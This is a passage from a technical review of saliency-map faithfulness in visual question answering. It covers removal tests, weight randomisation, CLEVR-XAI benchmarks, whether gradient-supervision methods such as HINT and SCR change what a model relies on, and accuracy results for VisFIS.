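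Image regions have no equivalent of the mask symbol. Ying and colleagues compared five replacements: vectors of zeros, vectors of negative ones, added noise, a random region from another example, and shuffled values. They picked negative ones because models trained with them had the highest average accuracy, at 69.5% against 69.4% for added noise. This is a sensible way to choose a training method, but it does not show that negative ones disturb an ordinary model least. A random region from another example is closer to the model's usual input, but it can bring in new evidence, such as a yellow banana. Liu and colleagues avoided relying on one method by averaging over three: dropping the region from the input, blocking attention to it, and setting its vector to zero.

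The other remedy is to train the model on partial inputs as well as complete ones. In Hase and colleagues' version, every training batch includes a second copy of each example that keeps the original label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on partial inputs rose by as much as 22.9 points. The choice of replacement for the removed words also almost stopped mattering.

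This training also changed the test results. Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. On one dataset, the best comprehensiveness they found was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on partial inputs. The ranking of methods changed too. On another dataset, a gradient-guided search had a much better sufficiency score than LIME for ordinary models (6.9 against 20.0, where lower is better), but a slightly worse one after the extra training (28.0 against 27.1). A ranking of explanation methods based on ordinary models may therefore partly reflect how those models react to blanked-out words.

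Ying and colleagues saw a similar shift in UpDn. Training on randomly hidden regions reduced comprehensiveness on CLEVR-XAI from 47.6 to 22.5 points and improved sufficiency from 34.7 to −5.3. (A negative value means that the model became more confident when it had only the top regions.)

Part of the fall in comprehensiveness may be real, and not only an effect of the fairer test, because the extra training may have made the model depend less on any one region. That training keeps the correct answer as the label even when the hidden regions include the evidence, so it rewards the model for guessing. UpDn's average confidence when it saw only irrelevant regions rose from 55% to 61%. The extra training makes the test more reliable, but it does so by changing the model being tested, so the results do not automatically apply to the UpDn models fine-tuned with HINT or SCR, which had no such training.

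### Randomising the model's weights

A test can also change the model instead of the image. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change the explanation of its answers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compute a map for a trained image classifier, randomise its last layer, and compute the map again. They continue layer by layer towards the input, comparing each new map with the original. They also train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compare its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

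The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the classifier. Such a map can convince a viewer by outlining a bird, even if the network cannot recognise birds.

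Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. With the signs included, the rank correlation between old and new maps dropped to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The maps stayed similar when the signs were ignored, and the bird remained visible because both methods multiply gradients by the input.

Passing this test proves little, although failing it is informative. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and gave every region a random score would pass easily. For UpDn, the gradient is a product of the model's weights, so it will nearly always change when they do. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low correlation between maps before and after randomisation and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the low correlation shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

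The outcome also depends on details of the procedure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome varied with how the new weights were drawn, and suggested that randomisation makes the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could then change because of the added noise. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images too. On tasks built to control for this, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed.

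### Pictures in which the evidence is known

CLEVR-XAI allows a test that changes neither the picture nor the model. Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, a VQA model that compares pairs of locations in an image, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They then checked whether each explanation highlighted the one object that the question was about. Mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls on that object:

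Mass accuracy = (sum of scores on the object) / (sum of scores over the whole image)

Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. It uses only the order of the pixels' scores.

These are the averages for simple questions that the model answered correctly. The last column gives the share of the score that fell on any object rather than the empty background.

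| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the answer's score back through the network, dividing it at each layer according to how much each unit contributed. This method did best, while the plain gradient put about half of its score on the wrong pixels. Object size explains some of the gradient's error. When the object was large, the gradient's mass accuracy rose to 0.82, but Grad-CAM's rose only to 0.29.

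The results are generous to every method because Arras and colleagues used the known answers to pick each method's best variant. With a black baseline, integrated gradients would have scored only 0.27 on both measures. Combining the colour channels by squaring their values gave the best mass accuracy, while taking the largest magnitude gave the best rank accuracy. Unlike HINT's sum, neither lets positive and negative values cancel.

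Guided backpropagation beat the gradient and Grad-CAM here, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues found. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomisation is too remote from explaining a real prediction. Their figures also show that guided backpropagation did more than trace edges. In scenes with three to ten objects, about four fifths of the score it put on objects fell on the right one, whereas an edge detector would have outlined them all. A method can evidently respond to the question and still be insensitive to some of the network's weights.

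These scores depend on both the quality of the explanation and whether the model used the right object. Suppose a model relies on the right object for 80% of questions and on a neighbouring object for the rest. A perfectly faithful explanation would score 0.80. A program that ignored the model and highlighted whatever object the question named would score 1.00. The false explanation would score higher because the benchmark measures plausibility, which matches faithfulness only if the model always uses the right object.

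Arras and colleagues defend the assumption with questions about colour, which a model can answer reliably only by using the object asked about. Scores on those questions were 0.49 for the gradient and 0.87 for layer-wise relevance propagation, almost the same as on the other questions. The argument is a good one here, because the model is right 98% of the time with eight possible colours. But it does not rule out legitimate use of other objects, since a model asked about "the tiny sphere" has to tell it apart from the larger ones. Scores also rose when the model was almost certain of its answer, from 0.85 to 0.90 for layer-wise relevance propagation, and Arras and colleagues accept that the scores partly reflect the state of the model.

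The argument is much weaker for UpDn on photographs, because the model often makes mistakes and can often guess correctly. Comparing several methods on the same model is safer than relying on a single score, since the model's mistakes are then the same for every method. Even then, a method with a built-in tendency to highlight objects has an advantage.

### Planted shortcuts

An engineer can largely determine what evidence a model uses by choosing the task it is trained on. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* does this with images that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learns to name the shape and another learns to name the digit, so a faithful method has to highlight different objects for the two networks when given the same image. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation did so, and their maps also differed from those of an untrained network.

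A planted shortcut makes the test harder by putting the evidence where a person would not look. One could use the grey squares that Ross and colleagues added to pictures of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network did badly once the square's shade stopped matching the digit, so it must have relied on the square. A faithful explanation should highlight the square, and one that highlights the digit is plausible but wrong. For VQA, an engineer could add a coloured dot to the corner of each training picture to signal the answer, confirm that accuracy collapses when the dots change, and check whether the explanation ranks the dot first.

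This test can distinguish faithful explanations from merely plausible ones, which CLEVR-XAI cannot do. But a planted dot is small, simple and decisive, so a method that finds it may still miss natural shortcuts spread over several regions. The most common shortcut in VQA is guessing from the question's wording, and in that case there is no image region for an explanation to highlight.

### Gradients against the alternatives in VQA

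The most direct comparison for VQA is in the appendix of *VisFIS*. Ying and colleagues computed sufficiency and comprehensiveness for several explanation methods on three datasets, using UpDn but not LXMERT. They first trained the models on inputs with randomly hidden regions, as Hase and colleagues recommend.

Keep-one-in, the opposite of leave-one-out, scores a region by how the model responds when only that region is left. SHAP hides many random combinations of regions and fits a score to each region so that the scores add up to the model's output. The figures below are in percentage points. The explanations are for the model's predicted answer, except where a row specifies the correct answer.

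| Method | CLEVR-XAI suff. (low is good) | CLEVR-XAI comp. (high is good) | VQA-HAT suff. | VQA-HAT comp. | GQA suff. | GQA comp. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-one-in | −5.2 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 10.6 | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Leave-one-out | −5.0 | 14.3 | −2.5 | 9.9 | −3.3 | 9.3 |
| Attention weights | 1.2 | 20.5 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Expected gradients | 5.2 | 12.4 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Gradient | 8.8 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
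| Gradient, correct answer | 5.0 | 16.0 | 13.2 | 5.5 | 15.6 | 3.0 |
| SHAP | 17.1 | 2.9 | 36.1 | 2.2 | 15.3 | 0.0 |

The summed gradient, which HINT and SCR train, did worse than attention weights and leave-one-out on both measures and all three datasets. The differences on VQA-HAT are uncertain because the margins of error are wide (about four points either way for the gradient). The differences are clear on GQA, where removing the regions with the highest gradients lowered the model's confidence by only 1.6 points, while removing those with the most attention lowered it by 11.3. The model was therefore using the picture to some extent, but the gradient mostly missed the regions it used.

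Leave-one-out and keep-one-in lead partly because they score regions by hiding them, and the test hides regions in the same way. CLEVR-XAI images have 15 regions here, so the top 10% is only one or two regions, and keep-one-in comes close to calculating the sufficiency score directly. Attention weights don't have this advantage, so they are a fairer comparison for gradients.

That comparison contradicts Selvaraju and colleagues, who found that gradients tracked the effect of masking much better than attention did. Differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement. Selvaraju and colleagues correlated complete rankings, most of which concern regions with little effect, while Ying and colleagues scored only the top of the ranking and used models trained on partial inputs. Neither paper tests which difference is responsible, so whether gradients are more faithful than attention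 in UpDn remains unsettled.

Insufficient sampling may explain some of SHAP's poor results, which surprised Ying and colleagues. They also tested average effect, a method that should match SHAP when the number of samples is large. The two methods had nearly the same sufficiency on CLEVR-XAI (17.1 and 17.4) but differed greatly on VQA-HAT (36.1 and 7.5) and GQA (15.3 and 1.7), where each image had 36 regions, although each explanation used 1,000 runs of the model. But sampling does not explain why both did badly on CLEVR-XAI, where they agreed.

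Explanations of the predicted answer were generally more faithful than explanations of the correct answer, as expected, because both measures track the model's confidence in its prediction. The plain gradient was an exception on CLEVR-XAI, where the gradient for the correct answer scored better on both measures. This is hard to explain if the plain gradient is faithful, since a faithful method should describe a prediction best when it explains the predicted answer.

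Expected gradients did better than the plain gradient in five of the six comparisons and practically matched it in the sixth. This fits the idea that saturation causes some of the plain gradient's errors. However, expected gradients took 1,000 runs per explanation. Hase and colleagues also found that the plain summed gradient did much worse than other methods on text.

Reich and colleagues ran a different check on GQA, selecting the questions on which UpDn kept its answer when given only the relevant objects and changed it when given only the irrelevant ones. This suggests that the model relied on the relevant objects, so a faithful explanation should rank them highest. On these questions, attention rankings scored 60.9% for matching the relevant objects, leave-one-out 29.8% and the region version of Grad-CAM 10.4%. On the remaining questions, where the match should be lower, they scored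 26.6%, 16.0% and 8.5%. Grad-CAM hardly distinguished the two groups. The low score for leave-one-out shows how much the methods disagree when explaining the same answers.

### What would count as a pass

No test has an agreed pass mark, and a sufficiency of 5 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking would score on the same model. As a reasonable minimum, removing the regions an explanation ranks highest should lower the model's confidence clearly more than removing the same number at random, and at least as much as removing those picked by a method that needs less compute, such as attention. This result should hold for several replacement values. The explanation should also highlight a planted shortcut, change when the model's weights change, and give scores near zero when the model does not use the picture.

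The summed gradient meets the easier parts of that standard. It depends on the model's weights, and related gradient methods can pick out the deciding object in simple scenes. But it compares poorly with attention in two separate studies of UpDn.

Attention has some of the best removal scores in the table, but by the reasoning of Adebayo and colleagues it would fail a randomisation test. UpDn computes its attention weights before the layers that combine picture and question, so randomising those later layers would leave the attention map unchanged. The randomisation and CLEVR-XAI results for guided backpropagation conflict in a similar way.

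Cui and Fan reject both removal tests and tests that assume the model works perfectly, calling such methods "very crude". They would instead measure how closely an explanation accounts for the change in the model's output from a stated baseline. This is a useful check that the credit adds up to the right total, but the total can still be divided wrongly among the parts of the input. For example, an explanation that credited the awning with the entire change would have no error in its total.

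Some evidence suggests that removal scores capture something real. Ying and colleagues looked at about 4 million predictions by UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI. Among explanations with good faithfulness scores, the answer was correct about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed closely with the human evidence and about 12.5% of the time when it disagreed. Among explanations with poor faithfulness scores, agreement with the human evidence had essentially no relation to accuracy. If the scores were pure noise, the two groups would not have differed in this way.

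They also found that faithfulness varies from question to question. Keeping only the top regions lowered the model's confidence by no more than one percentage point in 53% of cases on CLEVR-XAI, but by at least 25 points in 21%. Because an average doesn't show which kind of case a particular heatmap belongs to, a user has to hide the highlighted regions in that image and run the model again to find out.

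## Can training change the gradients without changing what the model relies on?

UpDn's summed gradient did poorly in removal tests even without being trained to match human evidence. HINT and SCR add another difficulty by deliberately changing the gradients. If a model can learn to produce gradients that match human evidence while still answering from the same evidence as before, the new gradients don't show that its grounding has improved.

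### Identical answers, different gradients

Suppose x₁ measures how yellow the bananas are, x₂ measures how yellow the awning above them is, and the two are equal in every image. One model scores the answer "yellow" as f = x₁, and another scores it as g = x₂. Both models give the same score on every image, so testing their accuracy on such data can't distinguish them, but the gradient of f is (1, 0) and the gradient of g is (0, 1). Any mixture a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ fits the data equally well and has the gradient (a, 1 − a).

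The data determine only the combined effect of x₁ and x₂ rising together, not how much of it belongs to each. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume that real inputs lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional space. Then, for any classifier and almost any target explanation, a second classifier exists that agrees with the first on all the data but has a gradient close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between that gradient and the target is at most d/D. UpDn's 36 regions contain 73,728 numbers in total, so if real images varied in only 1,000 independent ways, the bound would be about 0.014.

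The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that ordinary training would find it or that the two classifiers rely on the same things. In the example, f and g clearly rely on different things. For yellow bananas under a green awning, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, so f gives "yellow" a score of 1 and g gives it 0. Each gradient correctly describes its own model, and a loss that turned g into f would have improved both the model's reliance and its gradient. HINT was intended to have this effect. The answers alone don't determine whether a model learns to rely on the bananas or the awning, so training on human evidence could make the difference.

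Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. For both f and g, that part is (0.5, 0.5). The explanations are then identical and no longer show which model uses the awning.

Another construction comes closer to changing the gradient alone. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a tiny, rapid ripple can have a steep slope. Take a score s = v and add 0.001 × sin(1000v). The score changes by at most 0.001, but its slope now varies between 0 and 2. Setting v to 0, as a removal test might, still has almost the same effect, but the gradient may make v look unimportant or twice as important as it is. Ordinary training does little to encourage such ripples. A loss on the gradient rewards changes in slope, although nobody has shown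 that HINT produces changes like these.

### A term shared by every answer

Srinivas and Fleuret's main argument concerns models that use a softmax to turn answer scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Add the same function t(x) of the input to every score. Each exponential is then multiplied by exp(t), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every possible input. The gradient of each score does change:

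∂(sᵢ + t)/∂x = ∂sᵢ/∂x + ∂t/∂x

Suppose "yellow" has the score b, which depends on the bananas, and "green" has the score 0. Now add 3a to both scores, where a describes the awning. The sensitivity of the "yellow" score is still 1 for the bananas but now 3 for the awning, so the awning ranks first. But because both scores shift by the same amount, changing the awning affects neither probability. When b is 1, the probability of "yellow" is 0.73 in both models. Unlike f and g, these two models behave identically even on images that nobody has seen.

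Changing only the weights of a network's last layer can change the gradients of its raw scores without changing its output probabilities. If the layer computes each score as wᵢ · h, adding one vector u to every wᵢ adds u · h to every score, and softmax cancels this shared term. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the ordinary training loss has zero slope with respect to a shared term, so further training on the answers would not remove it. Lerma and Lucas also altered a standard image classifier by adding ten times the activity in the top left corner of its last pooling layer to every score. Grad-CAM maps computed from the raw scores moved to that corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze, while the output probabilities did not change. Maps computed from the probabilities did not move.

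A model could satisfy a loss that rewards human-looking gradients of the correct answer's raw score by adding a term shared by all the answers' scores. The loss would not detect the equal shift in the wrong answers' sensitivities. *Divisive Decisions* (Piland and Sweet, 2025) observes that earlier training methods of this kind used only the correct class's map. Its methods for two-class problems also use the wrong class's map, and it reports better generalisation. SCR's self-critical loss compares a wrong answer's sensitivity with that of the correct one, so a shared term would cancel. The penalty by Ross and colleagues also avoids the problem, because it acts on the gradient of log probabilities. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) reports that this choice also worked best in practice.

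The argument does not carry over directly to the original UpDn, which applies a separate sigmoid to each answer's score. Adding 2 to every raw score raises the confidence of an answer that scored 0 from 0.5 to 0.88, and the task loss penalises the rise if that answer is wrong. The model still returns the same answer, because all the scores rise equally. A shared term would therefore show up in UpDn's loss but not in its accuracy. Ying and colleagues treat the candidate answers as one probability distribution and differentiate the raw score. If they obtain that distribution with a softmax, as is usual, the argument applies fully to their models.

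### How much a gradient loss changes the model

A reasonable defence of HINT is that its loss reaches every trainable layer and the task loss limits how far the model can drift. Changing the gradient also changes how the model responds to small changes in its input. If the summed sensitivity to the banana region rises from 0.1 to 0.4, adding 0.01 to each component of that region raises the answer's score by about 0.004 instead of 0.001. Leaving aside terms shared by all answers, the model's behaviour near that image has changed. This doesn't show whether its response to removing the bananas altogether has also changed.

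Sometimes a gradient penalty also changes the model's behaviour a great deal. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* tests a penalty like that of Ross and colleagues on pictures of digits, each placed beside a simple coloured decoy. The decoy matched the correct label in training but a different label in the test. Test accuracy was 15.1% for an ordinary network and 72.5% for one trained with the penalty, so the penalty must have reduced reliance on the decoy. Combining the penalty with training on altered decoys raised accuracy to 96.9%.

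The size of the gradients was a misleading measure of the reduction. The median gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 in the network trained with the penalty alone, compared with 6.7 in a network trained to withstand changes to the decoy. Despite this difference, the two had similar accuracy, at 72.5% for the penalised network and 68.1% for the other. The penalty had also shrunk the gradients on the digit. The ratio of the decoy's gradient to the digit's was 0.26 in the penalised network and 0.05 in the other.

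The same paper proves that, for a simple type of statistical model, the output still changes with the irrelevant input even when the gradient is zero at every training example, and larger changes to that input produce larger changes in the output. On photographs from six ImageNet classes, the penalty raised a score for relying on relevant regions from 47.9 to 52.5, but accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3%.

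### Testing a model with its own training target

Measuring a model with the same gradient score it was trained on is partly circular. HINT's higher correlation with human maps is an example, and Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the measure "matches the intent" of their loss. The gain held on new images, but it cannot show that the gradients still reflect what the answers depend on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy, likewise treats training on explanations as no substitute for a separate test of faithfulness.

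To check whether training changed what the model relies on, a researcher should use a test that doesn't involve gradients. The researcher could hide the same regions of the image before and after training and compare how much the model's confidence changes. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead of raw scores, because a term added equally to every answer's score changes the raw scores but not the probabilities or accuracy.

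Even then, a difference between the two results is hard to interpret. A model may lose less confidence when regions are removed because it has become more robust, rather than because its explanation now picks out different regions. Srinivas and Fleuret dealt with this by using gradients from four differently trained image classifiers to choose which pixels to delete, then testing every choice on one standard classifier. They deleted the pixels that each map ranked as least important, so deletions based on a good map should reduce the classifier's accuracy only slightly.

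On this test, gradients from a classifier trained to keep its gradients small explained the standard classifier better than the standard classifier's own gradients did. This is some evidence that training can improve gradient maps. It also raises a doubt about the test, because a map from another model may score well by showing which parts of a picture are generally informative, without describing the particular model at all.

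### Measurements before and after training

For VQA, Ying and colleagues compared an ordinary UpDn model with one trained to align its explanations with the relevant objects in CLEVR-XAI. They aligned expected gradients but measured the results with keep-one-in, which uses no gradients, so the agreement figure below avoids the circularity of HINT's.

| | Ordinary training | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
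| Agreement with the relevant regions (rank correlation × 100) | 28.8 | 37.2 |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | 34.7 | 26.9 |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 47.6 | 35.2 |
| Accuracy given only relevant regions (%) | 48.8 | 61.2 |
| Confidence given only irrelevant regions (%) | 55.2 | 64.2 |

Alignment did change how the model behaved. It answered more questions correctly from the relevant regions alone, and its keep-one-in scores matched the dataset's masks of the relevant objects more closely. But it also became more confident when it was given only irrelevant regions, so it had not learned to depend on the relevant ones.

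One faithfulness measure improved and the other worsened. The model lost less confidence than before when it saw only the top regions, but also when those regions were removed. Both changes would occur if the model depended less on any particular region. Ying and colleagues found a trade-off between the two measures across their models and concluded that supervising explanations generally does not make a model easier to explain. The one exception came from training the model's answers to partial images.

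Their study measured faithfulness with keep-one-in, so it does not show whether the trained gradients themselves became more or less faithful. It may also make HINT look better than it is. Expected gradients are computed at points between the real input and a blanked one, so aligning them trains the model partly on blanked regions, whereas aligning HINT's plain gradient does not. Reich and colleagues tested HINT itself by removing objects and found only a small gain in grounding.

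There are closer comparisons in image classification. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied a classifier of brain tumours in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They added a training loss that rewards Grad-CAM maps that move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The loss uses no human outlines. After this training, the map's highest point fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of cases, up from 27.2%, and the share of the map's total score inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

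Three removal tests did not show a matching gain. When Akter and colleagues restored pixels in order of importance, average confidence rose from 0.73 to 0.78, which is an improvement. But it also rose from 0.36 to 0.41 when they deleted pixels in that order, where lower is better. A third test, which removes whole patches, gave 0.57 for both models. The first two differences are smaller than the variation between groups of patients, and the study used one random seed, so a modest gain or loss in faithfulness could have gone unnoticed. The tumour type in this dataset is also partly predictable from parts of the image outside the tumour, so a map that moves into the tumour could be moving away from evidence the classifier uses.

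*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) gives the most direct comparison. They trained chest X-ray classifiers with GradMask, which penalizes gradients outside a marked area, and compared the models' gradient maps with occlusion maps. In one task, 90% of the training images showing an enlarged heart came from one source, while most of those in the test came from another source. In the other, 90% of the pneumonia images showed one X-ray view in training and the opposite view in the test. The overlap scores run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

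| Task and training | Overlap, gradient map | Overlap, occlusion map | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, ordinary | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Enlarged heart, GradMask | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Pneumonia, ordinary | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Pneumonia, GradMask | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

On the heart task, both maps improved, but the occlusion map improved only about half as much as the gradient map. On the pneumonia task, only the gradient map improved. A term shared by the two class scores is unlikely to be the cause, because GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the scores, where such a term cancels. However, the occlusion maps use raw scores, which makes them less reliable than maps based on probabilities.

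Under ordinary training, the pneumonia classifier's AUC was 0.20, which means that it relied mostly on the X-ray view, which pointed to the wrong answer in the test. GradMask reduced that reliance but left the classifier at chance, and occlusion gave no sign that it had come to rely on the marked areas of the lungs. The best AUC on this task, 0.68, came from a method that trains the network to respond alike to the whole image and to a copy with the pixels outside the marked area shuffled. Its gradient overlap was 0.08 and its occlusion overlap was 0.04, both lower than under ordinary training.

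## Does supervision work better when it trains behaviour as well as gradients?

Besides supervising a model's gradients, engineers can train its answers on altered images, some with the relevant regions and some without them. VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision) does both. Ying and colleagues designed it in response to the finding that HINT and SCR did as well with random importance scores as with human ones.

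### The four objectives

VisFIS first divides the image regions into relevant and irrelevant by applying a threshold to the human importance scores. Let x_rel be the image with only its relevant regions and x_irr the image with only its irrelevant regions. In both, a vector of −1s replaces each missing region. Let f(x) be the model's probabilities for all candidate answers, and y the correct answer.

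The relevant-only objective trains the model to answer correctly from the relevant regions:

L_rel = CrossEntropy(f(x_rel), y)

For the green bananas at the market stand, the model has to answer "green" when the awning is missing.

The uncertainty objective trains the model not to favour any answer when it has only irrelevant regions:

L_unc = KL(uniform, f(x_irr))

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose "yellow" and "green" are the only candidate answers. When the bananas are missing, the loss is 0.51 if the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and zero if it gives them 0.5 each.

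This objective directly penalises guessing from the question's wording, which a penalty on gradients cannot do. A model that guesses still answers "yellow" confidently when the bananas are missing. However, Hudson and Manning's objection applies here, because "yellow" is a reasonable guess about unseen bananas. *Evidence-RL* (2026) applies a related idea to large vision-language models. It gives a correct answer a higher reward if hiding the relevant object lowers that answer's probability more than hiding other areas of the same size does.

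The other two objectives act on the explanation. Let s be the list of the model's sensitivities to all the regions and H the list of human scores. The importance penalty pushes the sensitivities of irrelevant regions towards zero:

L_pen = Σ |sᵢ| / ‖s‖, summed over the irrelevant regions

The alignment objective makes the sensitivities proportional to the human scores:

L_align = −cos(s, H) = −(s · H) / (‖s‖ ‖H‖)

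(The paper prints this loss without the minus sign, which would train the two lists to disagree.)

In the earlier example for HINT, three regions had human scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and sensitivities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The cosine of these two lists is 0.69. It would be 1 if the sensitivities were proportional to the human scores, as 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1 are. Dividing every sensitivity by 100 would leave the cosine at 0.69 but would also divide HINT's ranking loss by 100. The importance penalty is unaffected by this scaling too, because it divides by ‖s‖. A model therefore cannot reduce the cosine-based loss or the importance penalty merely by becoming less sensitive to the whole picture.

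VisFIS adds the four losses to the ordinary loss for wrong answers, each with its own weight.

### The test design

Ying and colleagues trained UpDn on CLEVR-XAI (83,000 training questions), a sample of GQA (101,000) and VQA-HAT (36,000). They trained LXMERT only on CLEVR-XAI, because its pretraining had already used the other two sources. For GQA, they set a region's human score to its largest overlap with any box annotated as relevant. They used HINT's formula for the other two datasets.

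They made an out-of-distribution test for each dataset with a milder version of the VQA-CP procedure. They put 80% of each group of questions on one side of the split and 20% on the other, rather than keeping each group whole. They chose their settings on held-out questions that matched the training data, which avoids the mistake of tuning on the out-of-distribution test. For VQA-HAT, their main results cover only "other" questions, where lucky guesses are rare.

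The main comparison without human evidence was random region removal, which trains the model to answer correctly with a new random selection of regions hidden each time. This is a stricter comparison than UpDn alone, because practice with incomplete images could help a model even if nobody had marked the evidence.

They also tested GradMask and two other methods designed for image classifiers. Those two, by Chang and colleagues (2021) and Singla and colleagues (2022), combine a gradient penalty with training on the relevant regions alone. The first shuffles the values in the irrelevant regions, and the second adds noise to them.

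### Accuracy, and a retest of HINT and SCR

These are UpDn's accuracies in percent, on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) tests.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI ID | CLEVR-XAI OOD | GQA ID | GQA OOD | VQA-HAT ID | VQA-HAT OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 71.37 | 36.80 | 51.82 | 31.80 | 37.53 | 28.76 |
| Random region removal | 71.72 | 39.08 | 51.59 | 31.65 | 37.99 | 29.34 |
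| HINT | 71.32 | 37.96 | 51.38 | 31.99 | 36.93 | 27.38 |
| SCR | 71.48 | 37.31 | 51.54 | 31.61 | 37.24 | 28.26 |
| GradMask | 71.22 | 37.54 | 52.10 | 31.99 | 37.66 | 28.73 |
| Chang and colleagues | 70.77 | 35.38 | 50.29 | 30.40 | 32.55 | 17.98 |
| Singla and colleagues | 71.54 | 38.25 | 52.42 | 32.58 | 38.28 | 29.25 |
| VisFIS | 72.82 | 43.78 | 54.81 | 34.88 | 38.75 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random cues | 69.70 | 33.28 | 49.82 | 29.93 | 37.16 | 27.51 |

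VisFIS was the most accurate method on all three datasets, both in and out of distribution. Out of distribution, it beat the better of the two baselines by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.1 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. It also raised in-distribution accuracy by 0.8 to 3.0 points. A method that only weakened language priors would probably lower in-distribution accuracy, as HINT and SCR did on VQA v2.

Neither HINT nor SCR was significantly better than the best baseline on any of these tests. On CLEVR-XAI's out-of-distribution test, HINT scored 1.2 points above UpDn alone but 1.1 points below random region removal. On VQA-HAT with all question types included, HINT scored 37.95% out of distribution and SCR 38.53%, against 38.95% for UpDn alone, so testing only "other" questions does not explain the lack of a gain there.

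The earlier gains may have disappeared partly because of how Ying and colleagues chose the settings. They tuned the weight of the HINT and SCR losses on CLEVR-XAI without using the out-of-distribution test, and settled on 0.001 for UpDn. If these losses help mainly by disrupting priors, they lower in-distribution accuracy, so this procedure would favour a weight too small to disrupt the priors much. The milder split also leaves less to gain from disrupting them. The retest therefore suggests that the gains on VQA-CP depended on that benchmark and on how the original teams set up their training, but it does not contradict those gains.

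The size of VisFIS's advantage depends heavily on the split. When Ying and colleagues divided CLEVR-XAI at random three more times, VisFIS beat UpDn alone by 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points out of distribution, compared with 7.0 points on the main split. The main split was also much harder for UpDn alone, which scored 50% to 59% on the others. They did not include random region removal in this check, so the results do not show how much of the smaller gains came from human evidence.

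LXMERT gained less. Its out-of-distribution accuracy on CLEVR-XAI rose from 73.76% to 74.83% with VisFIS and to 74.56% with HINT. The tuned weights for LXMERT were only 0.001 for the importance penalty and one millionth for alignment, compared with 1 for each in UpDn. The scale of a loss affects how much a given weight matters, but these values suggest that training the explanations did little for LXMERT.

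### What the random cues show

With random cues, VisFIS scored 33.28% on the main out-of-distribution test, 10.5 points below its score with human evidence. Unlike HINT and SCR, VisFIS therefore does better with human evidence than with random cues. But the 10.5-point difference overstates the value of the human evidence, because random cues lower the score of VisFIS to 3.5 points below that of UpDn alone.

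Random cues do harm because they can train the model to use the wrong evidence. If they mark the awning as relevant and the bananas as irrelevant, the relevant-only objective trains the model to answer "green" from the awning, and the uncertainty objective trains it not to answer when it has the bananas. The same random regions stay hidden throughout training, so the model never trains on a better selection. Random region removal does not have this fault, so the 4.7-point advantage over it is a fairer estimate of what the human evidence adds.

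Ying and colleagues also gave random cues to one objective at a time and kept the human evidence for the other three. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 43.78% to 36.70% when the relevant-only objective had random cues, to 39.58% for alignment and to 41.87% for uncertainty. It was 44.20% when the importance penalty had random cues, slightly higher than with human ones. The original random-cue result therefore holds for the importance penalty, which is one of the two gradient objectives in VisFIS.

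### What each objective adds

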